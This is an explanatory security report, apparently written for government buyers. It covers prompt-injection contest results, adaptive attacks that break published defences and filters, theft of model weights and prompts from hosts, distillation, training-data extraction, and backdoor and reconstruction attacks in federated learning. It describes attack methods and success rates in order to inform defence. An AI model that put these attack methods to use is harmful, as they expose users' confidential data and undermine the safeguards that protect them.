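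Contestants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and safety, which could easily be due to chance, and think that each developer's training methods matter more.

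The contestants had advantages that most attackers lack. They could see the conversation so far, knew which action they had to cause, and could revise an attack after watching it fail. The organisers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that use a single planted message. A foreign intelligence service could exceed those rates, since it could send follow-up messages and work for much longer than three weeks.

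*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million injection attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. On average, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest when the goal was to make the agent do something its rules prohibited, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. When the researchers retried a selected subset of the attacks, ten tries were enough to break most models on nearly every task.

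The two contests are poor evidence of a trend in either direction, even though 27.1% is far above the later contest's 0.5% to 8.5%. The 2025 percentages must use a smaller denominator or a different kind of average, because 62,000 is only 3.4% of 1.8 million. In the 2026 contest, the overall rate was 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the attacks that contestants chose to submit for judging. The tasks and models also differed between the contests.

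### The developers' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on how it tested the model. Gray Swan tried 1,804 attacks drawn from its contests. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the success rate after 15 attempts was lowest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and between 24% and 53% for most.

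Those attacks came from a fixed collection. For a harder test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker trained on the same tasks used in the test. The table gives Fable 5.1's results with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

| Task | Attack | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Tasks broken at least once, with safeguards |
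|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, older version | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Written against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Shade had 200 attempts at each task, while the browsing attacks had ten. Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker would not know the target's set-up and would risk detection by trying so often. That is a fair point about the 56.87%, but the results still varied widely. With its safeguards on, the same model resisted every attack in one setting and failed on 36 of 40 tasks in another.

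A result from one setting can mislead. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested it may have solved prompt injection in browsers. But the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding tasks, with or without the safeguards. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browsing tasks, but that result is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2.7%. The people who wrote those attacks also had no chance to adapt them to the safeguards.

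Most of Fable 5.1's failures in coding happened because Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking and hands suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model received about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although the screening may have removed the most dangerous ones first. Screening for hacking seems to have made attacks through planted instructions easier. A ministry would miss this if it tested only the new model and not the whole service.

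Scores also depend on the test. Opus 5's failure rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released it and 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card, which used a newer set of attacks and a somewhat different set-up.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

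Other developers have given buyers less information. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 did not break down attack success rates by type of agent. Even a detailed card can summarize its results in an unbalanced way. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card reported that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, but gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline.

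### Why a low success rate is still a problem

Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, each independently of the others. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. Even with a 0.1% success rate, an attacker who sent the same email to a thousand inboxes would get one leak on average.

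Repeated attempts are correlated, because a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a similar one. The Decoder reports that a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The simple formula, which assumes independence, therefore overstates how much an attacker gains from trying again, though 63% is still a high success rate.

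This dependence helps the attacker when many organisations share a model, because an attack that has worked once is quite likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded a second time. An attacker could practise on a private account and send only an attack that worked to all ten ministries. If it worked half the time at each ministry, independently, about five would lose a file, and the chance that all ten escaped would be roughly 0.1%. The attack would succeed less often if the ministries' tools and settings differed from those on the practice account.

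Using models from different suppliers gives only limited protection, because attacks that beat one model often work on others. In the contest's follow-up set, 44 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. These attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

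### Training and labels

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in outside text. This does not make the model less convenient to use, and the large differences between models in the contests suggest that it helps. It is hard to know how much it helps, because developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team used programs that repeatedly revised an attack based on the results, and a contest with more than 500 people, and broke most of the defences over 90% of the time. One of the defences was a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against it 2% of the time, while adaptive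 attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Labels did no better. Two methods, marking which text to trust and repeating the user's request after the outside text, kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to each defence raised it above 95% for both. Few attackers would put in so much effort, so 95% is not an estimate of the share of files a ministry would lose. But a buyer should still ask whether the attackers in a supplier's test knew about the defence and had time to work around it.

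### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks incoming text for planted instructions or checks the agent's actions before they happen. Nasr and colleagues got past three commercial or open filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Their attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which outsiders normally can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers.

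Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block genuine ones. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails would block nine attacks and about 100 genuine emails a day. Someone would have to check the blocked emails, or the ministry would lose the genuine ones.

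In the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's filters cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the number of tasks in which Shade succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. For Claude Sonnet 5, the filters cut the share of successful attempts only from 19.47% to 15.76%. A filter forces the attacker to try more often, which helps mainly if someone is watching for repeated attempts. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because failed actions may be an early sign of an attacker refining a method.

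### Asking the user

The assistant could ask the official before it sends anything. This would stop the leak in Lisbon if the request named the file and the outside address and the official read it. The Invariant Labs demonstration shows how approval fails when it covers a tool rather than each use of it. Asking about every action avoids that problem but takes up the user's time, and an official who sees fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

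Anthropic's "auto mode" uses a program that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, in addition to the filter on incoming text. In the browsing tests, the combination reduced the share of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. David C relays a simple version for language models: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the ministry cannot open the archive, so the assistant should not be able to open it while reading the stranger's email. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it works even if the planted text easily fools the model. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer carry out a request such as "Reply to this email and attach the latest draft"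 in one step.

Some designs keep more of the assistant's usefulness by preventing outside text from choosing actions. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on this approach, in 2025. In a simple version, one model sees only the official's request and writes a plan to open the email, summarise it and show the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. Ordinary software carries out the plan and handles the summary purely as data, which is about as close as anyone can get to the empty slot in a parameterised query. The planted sentence can still spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends a file.

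The comparison no longer holds when a step depends on what the email contains. If the plan is to send the draft to whatever address the email gives, an attacker who can write part of the email can supply the address. The software would then have to track where the address came from and either refuse to use it or ask the official. An open-ended request such as "Deal with whatever Marta needs" is even harder to secure, because nobody can write the plan before reading her email.

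None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used this kind of design, so their results don't count against it. The case for it rests mostly on logic, because a model without tools cannot send a file, whatever it reads. For a ministry that handles negotiating drafts, that seems a better basis for trust than a low failure rate on a test run by others. David C says that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

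### What is known of criminal use

Criminals have started to use indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

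How often these attacks happen is much less certain. Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. A detection is not a successful attack, and some of the increase may come from better detectors, wider use of agents or researchers running tests. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, false alarms would also make up about half of a 1% total. Successful attacks are even harder to count, because an official whose assistant followed planted instructions but still gave an accurate summary of a conference agenda would have no reason to report anything.

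## How are AI models and the data entrusted to them stolen?

Thieves can steal a ministry's draft without manipulating its AI assistant, because copies of the draft pass through computers owned by the supplier and the supplier's own suppliers. Other thieves want the model itself or the text used to train it.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Who bears most of the harm |
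|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A way into the developer's servers, or an insider | The complete model | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against |
| Distillation | Accounts, and money for many questions | A model with some of the same abilities | The developer |
| Extracting training data | Permission to ask the model questions | Scattered passages of text | People whose text the developer trained on |
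| Breaching a host | A key, password or flaw at the host or its suppliers | Prompts, files and more keys | The host's customers, and their customers |

### Stealing the weights

Weights are files, so a thief has to reach a machine that holds them and then get a very large copy out. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would need about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

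A developer can slow this down by capping the traffic that leaves those servers. At one megabyte per second, the copy would take 23 days, leaving a reasonable chance that someone would notice. The same cap allows about 2,500 simultaneous answers at 400 characters a second, because text is tiny compared with weights. A thief can shrink the copy by rounding each weight to half a byte, which cuts the time to about six days but somewhat reduces the model's quality, and an insider can avoid the cap by copying the weights onto a disk.

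Insiders can work for a developer's customers as well as for the developer. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models with rounded weights.

The developer loses its investment, which Gekker and colleagues put at billions of dollars for the most advanced models. Other people may lose more, because a thief can fine-tune away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. If the stolen model were the one behind the ministries' assistant, the thief could also test planted instructions on it repeatedly without leaving a trace in the supplier's logs.

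The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as their top priority. These experts were in a position to know, but their testimony does not include a count of attempts, so it is little help in estimating how often states succeed.

### RAND's five security levels

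*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of protection. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
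| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agency on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The early steps are mostly basic precautions, such as keeping few copies of the weights and limiting who can access them. The later ones require specialised hardware and isolated data centres. RAND thought that reaching the fifth level would probably require help from national security agencies.

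Each level describes an attacker with a given budget, and it is hard to verify that a developer could stop that attacker. A developer can list its controls, but only very demanding tests could support a judgement that they would stop a hundred professionals working for a year. When Anthropic tightened its protection of model weights in May 2025, it said that the new measures did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That puts its goal at the time at roughly the third level, but does not show that it met that goal.

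The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth in importance, but their list of the ten most cost-effective measures left it out and included government-backed background checks on staff. Only seven experts assessed how difficult the measures would be, so the cost-effectiveness ranking is a rough guide, though it makes sense that vetting employees would be easier than designing a new chip.

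A developer at level 4 could still leak a ministry's draft. RAND's levels concern the weights, and customers' documents often sit on other machines.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This requires no break-in. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

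Collecting a model's answers to train an imitation of it can be cheap. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $10,000. The imitator still has to pay for training, and the imitation usually performs worse than the original on tasks that the questions did not cover. But the answers provide worked examples that would have been very expensive to write by hand.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach, so the model's developer has to notice that the accounts are linked. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a US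 congressional committee that month.

Anthropic can tell from its logs that coordinated accounts asked a suspicious set of questions, but not how much of a rival's ability came from the answers. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs.

Whether training a copy on a model's answers is theft depends on what one thinks the developer has lost. The developer still has its weights, and somebody paid for most of the answers. Critics also point out that the leading developers trained on other people's writing without asking. But the copier used fraudulent accounts, broke the terms of service, and skipped expensive research that someone else had paid for. "Fraud and breach of contract" seems a better description than "theft", and it doesn't require anyone to settle who owns a model's answers. Copying also raises a safety concern, because the copy may pick up the original's abilities without its refusals.

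Developers can't encrypt a model's answers, because customers have to read them, but they can hide its reasoning, the step-by-step working that makes especially good training material. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper, but the researchers' demonstration isn't evidence that a rival has used the flaw.

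### Recovering training data

A model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data word for word. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were copied from the training data, and confirmed that 604 were. Some contained people's names and contact details. Two years later Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced other text instead, including training data. With about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages.

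Those models are old, and OpenAI blocked the repeated-word trick. Secret text extracted this way is also hard to verify, whatever the model. The researchers confirmed their finds by comparing them with text already on the web, but a spy who gets a plausible paragraph of a secret treaty has no original to compare it with and can't easily tell whether it came from the training data or was made up.

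If the ministries' supplier fine-tuned the shared model on their drafts, an official in one country might receive a sentence from another country's draft. Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in the training data, and ministries copy standard negotiating positions from draft to draft. Removing duplicates helps, but keeping the drafts out of training is safer. Joint training has a related problem, because the updates that the partners exchange can reveal something about their data.

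### The Fireworks breaches

Documents can leak from the company that runs a model even if the model never trained on them. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's notice of 9 November attributed it to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. The intruders used Fireworks' own credentials, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) points out that the company has not explained how they got them. The intruders reached settings for evaluation jobs, where customers had stored API keys (passwords that let one program use another).

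At first Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. By November its investigators had found that the intruders had also accessed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights.

The second breach began on 23 October, when somebody attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder reached the machines through that company and ran a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the breach included tens of thousands of files.

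Fireworks links the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reports that Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day at some organisations. Customers' documents may therefore have been a secondary target for these thieves.

One of them was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) sets out how it learned of the damage:

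- 2 November: Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only artificial test data in it.
- 3 and 4 November: Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes everything it had stored there.
- 6 November: Fireworks says that the intruders may have accessed customer data after all.
- 8 November: Fireworks confirms which data. It includes transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI.
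- 9 November: Notion contacts the affected customers.

The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Deleting the data on 4 November was sensible, but it couldn't remove copies someone had already taken. Notion has not said which intrusion exposed the transcripts. If it was the second, customers heard 16 days later about a break-in that had started two suppliers away from Notion.

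*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service, which runs models for customers and by default does not store their prompts or the answers. That can be true even though Notion users' conversations were stolen. Notion had sent the transcripts to Fireworks for a feature that classified how customers used AI, so Fireworks' assurances about its inference service may not have covered them.

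The damage went further at the coding company Cursor. A key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents, which contained other passwords. David reports that this led to a supply chain attack in which Cursor's marketplace cache served a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Uber lost driver's licence data from a cloud environment it had built for its AI vendor, and its alerts did not fire because the intruder was using the vendor's valid credentials. All three companies point to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

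Other AI companies have had similar incidents. SecurityWeek reports that a breach at the supplier Braintrust in May 2026 probably exposed keys that its customers used to access AI models. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) discloses that a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier, affected some OpenAI users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials.

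The ministries could reduce this kind of damage without knowing how the next intruder will get in. David advises sending vendors as little data as possible, limiting what each key can access and which networks it works from, and practising cutting a vendor off quickly. Someone also has to identify the vendors' own vendors.

### The Dragos study

Fireworks found its own intruders, whereas *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to catch thieves that the hosts had missed. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing bait that no honest recipient had any reason to use.

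The bait included unique web addresses and real keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If someone tried a key, AWS recorded the attempt, and Dragos could look up which prompt had contained the key, where that prompt had been sent and under which privacy setting.

To find out whose computers the prompts passed through, Dragos put an image address in each request so that any system fetching the image revealed itself, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each company along the route wrapped its own error message around the previous one. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

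Attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

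In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which means that the host should not routinely store them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The setting protects requests from a thief who searches the archive later, but not from one who copies them as they come in.

Some leaks came from the people running the models rather than from intruders. On an open marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers recorded customers' prompts and tried to log in with the passwords they found there. One person in France made the login attempts by hand.

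Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. This is harder to interpret because a security scanner may open links automatically. MiniMax gave that explanation for its own systems on 24 November, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and said it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders in the requests it checked. A scanner doesn't explain everything that happened at the unnamed laboratory in Dragos's study. Twenty-four days after one prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so someone must have kept a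 copy of the rest.

The study is strong evidence that theft from AI hosts happens and that the hosts can miss it, but much weaker evidence about any particular host. Dragos did not name the three hosts, and customers can't calculate a breach rate from the two million prompts without knowing how many went to each company and when. The bait also detects only thieves who use it, and a spy who wanted fisheries drafts might never try a key. If an intruder copies everything but tries only one key in a hundred, and 50 of the stolen keys belong to Dragos, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them raises an alarm.

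Some stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. This fits the evidence, but nobody has published confirmation.

OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosts, acted on the results. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each one a provider's entry point for a particular model), some only as a precaution. It has not said whether its three providers are the same as Dragos's. OpenRouter is also adapting the bait to run such tests continuously. An intermediary can do this for thousands of customers who would never do it themselves.

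### Confidential computing

Hosts normally encrypt documents in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before working on them. An intruder who controls the machine can read them then. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by processing the documents in a protected area of the hardware, whose memory stays encrypted to the rest of the machine and to the host's own administrators.

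For the ministries' assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The ministry's program checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the ministry has approved.
3. If they match, the program encrypts the draft so that only the protected area can read it.
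4. The model translates the draft there and returns the result in encrypted form.

A developer can protect weights in the same way, by releasing the decryption key only to approved software on approved chips. An employee of the hosting company could then copy the encrypted file but not use it. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this technology fourth in importance, though it too is missing from their ten most cost-effective measures.

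A matching hash shows only that the expected software is running, so someone still has to inspect the code for bugs and logging. Requests also have to stay encrypted until they reach the protected area. If the host decrypts them at its entrance to decide where to send them, a thief there can read them.

The chips' security can fail. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between the processor and memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for the signature in the first step. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest data centre technician or a government that can order a technician to cooperate.

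Confidential computing also doesn't stop data from leaving through normal channels. Someone distilling a model or extracting its training data uses answers that the system is designed to send, and an assistant that follows a planted instruction will email the draft from inside the protected area. Confidential computing might not have protected Notion's transcripts either. They were stored in a dataset, and if a stolen credential gives an intruder the same access as a legitimate user, the storage system will decrypt the files for the intruder too.

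## Can organisations train a model together without trusting each other?

Suppose hospitals in five countries want a model that warns doctors when a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. None has enough patients to train a good one alone. Privacy law may stop them from pooling their records, and after thefts like those at Fireworks they may not want to hand the records to a host. Federated learning would let them train one model while each hospital keeps its records on its own computers. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Nordic and Baltic countries take a major step toward the future* describes a real project of this kind. Five statistics offices could use the same procedure.

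### How federated learning works

1. A coordinator sends the current model to all five hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a while.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which lists how much every weight changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, often dozens of times or more, until the model stops improving.

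The coordinator normally uses a weighted average:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ, where pᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

- Wₜ₋₁ and Wₜ are the model's weights before and after round t.
- n is the number of hospitals.
- Δᵢ is the update from hospital i.
- mᵢ is the number of records hospital i trained on.
- pᵢ is hospital i's share of all the records, so a hospital with 3,000 of 10,000 records has a share of 0.3.

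Federated training can produce a model as good as one trained on pooled data. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated it with blood counts from 25 donation centres to predict iron deficiency. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Models trained at a single centre averaged 0.845, while the federated model and a model trained on the pooled data both averaged 0.872.

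Even when each hospital keeps its own records, its partners may not be trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that federated learning does not ensure the integrity of what each participant contributes, so a partner can send a harmful update. The coordinator or another partner can also try to reconstruct private records from honest updates. The defences against these two threats conflict, because somebody must inspect the updates to catch a harmful one, but the hospitals have good reason to hide them from anyone who might reconstruct records.

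### Harmful updates

Suppose the five hospitals have equal numbers of records. For a single weight, four of them send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −20. The mean is (4.0 − 20) / 5 = −3.2, so the model moves the wrong way. The fifth hospital can make the mean equal any number x by sending 5x − 4. Even if the hospital is not malicious, an intruder on its network or a batch of mislabelled scans could move the model the wrong way.

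A more patient attacker would plant a backdoor. This is like poisoning public text, except that the attacker's contribution is guaranteed a place in the training. *Secure yet fragile* reports tests on medical images in which backdoors planted through plain averaging worked on up to 99.93% of triggered images in one dataset and 100% in another.

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median of the five updates is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.97. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, here one of the two 1.0s. The median and trimmed mean treat each weight separately, whereas Krum compares whole updates.

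These rules work less well against attackers who avoid extremes. If two of the five hospitals are attackers and the honest three send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the attackers can pull the median down to 0.9 by both sending 0.9. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes an older attack, A Little Is Enough, that works in roughly this way. Another older attack, Neurotoxin, hides a backdoor in weights that honest partners seldom change.

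Many published attacks assume conditions that attackers rarely get. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues reran well-known attacks in more practical settings and found that several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model. They studied training on large numbers of phones and other devices, where the coordinator picks a few at random each round. If it picks ten out of 100, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 devices to have at least four of the ten in nearly every round.

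This is little reassurance for a group of five hospitals, because all of them take part in every round, so a single compromised hospital supplies 20% of the updates each time. The software may not help either, since 11 of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer no robust averaging.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust rules on groups of four to six real hospitals or regions. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. Some rules cannot work with so few partners. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, so it needs at least five hospitals to withstand one attacker.

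Differences in how much data each organisation holds cause more trouble. In a dataset of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. If the coordinator weights the median by data share, the result is always that centre's update, and the other five have no influence even if that centre is dishonest. If the coordinator ignores size, a centre with 351 images counts as much as one with 9,930.

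Malkani had each hospital act as the attacker in turn and compared the result with a run that left that hospital out. When the largest skin centre attacked, rules that ignored size lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy because the centre's honest data was missing, but only another 2.3 to 3.8 points from the attack itself. With rules that depended on size, the attack reduced accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. The models were small and simple, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the problem with a weighted median comes from its arithmetic and doesn't depend on the size of the model.

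Robust rules also penalise honest partners whose data are unusual. In Malkani's heart disease data, they discounted updates from the smallest hospital, which was in Switzerland. If the fifth hospital had honestly reported 3.0 instead of −20, because patients in its country were different, the median would still have been 1.0. This is a real drawback for a project meant to learn from different populations.

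### Reconstructing records from updates

A patient's record can be recovered from a list of changes to weights, in the simplest case by division alone. Many models begin with a layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and responds only if the total is above zero. Suppose that a unit responds to just one patient in a training batch, aged 67 with a blood pressure of 150. The update then contains some number c for the constant, and c times the patient's values for the two weights. If c is 0.02, these numbers are 0.02, 1.34 and 3.0. Dividing the last two by the first gives 67 and 150.

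*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this trick to whole batches. After recovering one record, the program subtracts that record's effect from the update, which often leaves another record alone at some unit. A coordinator that did not tamper with the model recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. An earlier attack of this type recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's weights. The new attack works only if every unit in the first layer receives the whole input and each update comes from a single training step.

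Most earlier research used a slower method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the update it would have produced, and adjusts the noise until the calculated update matches the real one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces how later attacks moved from single images to large batches and text.

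Those demonstrations are now mostly outdated as evidence about image models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tried the matching method on modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker, including batches of one image. The attack recovered at best vague colour from most models. The most vulnerable standard model, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise.

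Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, but they acknowledge that they used one target image per setting and did not give the attacker a generative model of what such images usually look like. They also warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different attacks on different kinds of model. Together they suggest that hospitals can make reconstruction much harder through ordinary design choices, such as training for many steps before sending an update, but they do not justify a general assurance that patient data cannot be reconstructed. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (Tian, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports that attackers could not reconstruct patient data from the parameters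 the hospitals sent, but a failed attack can show only that the methods tried did not work.

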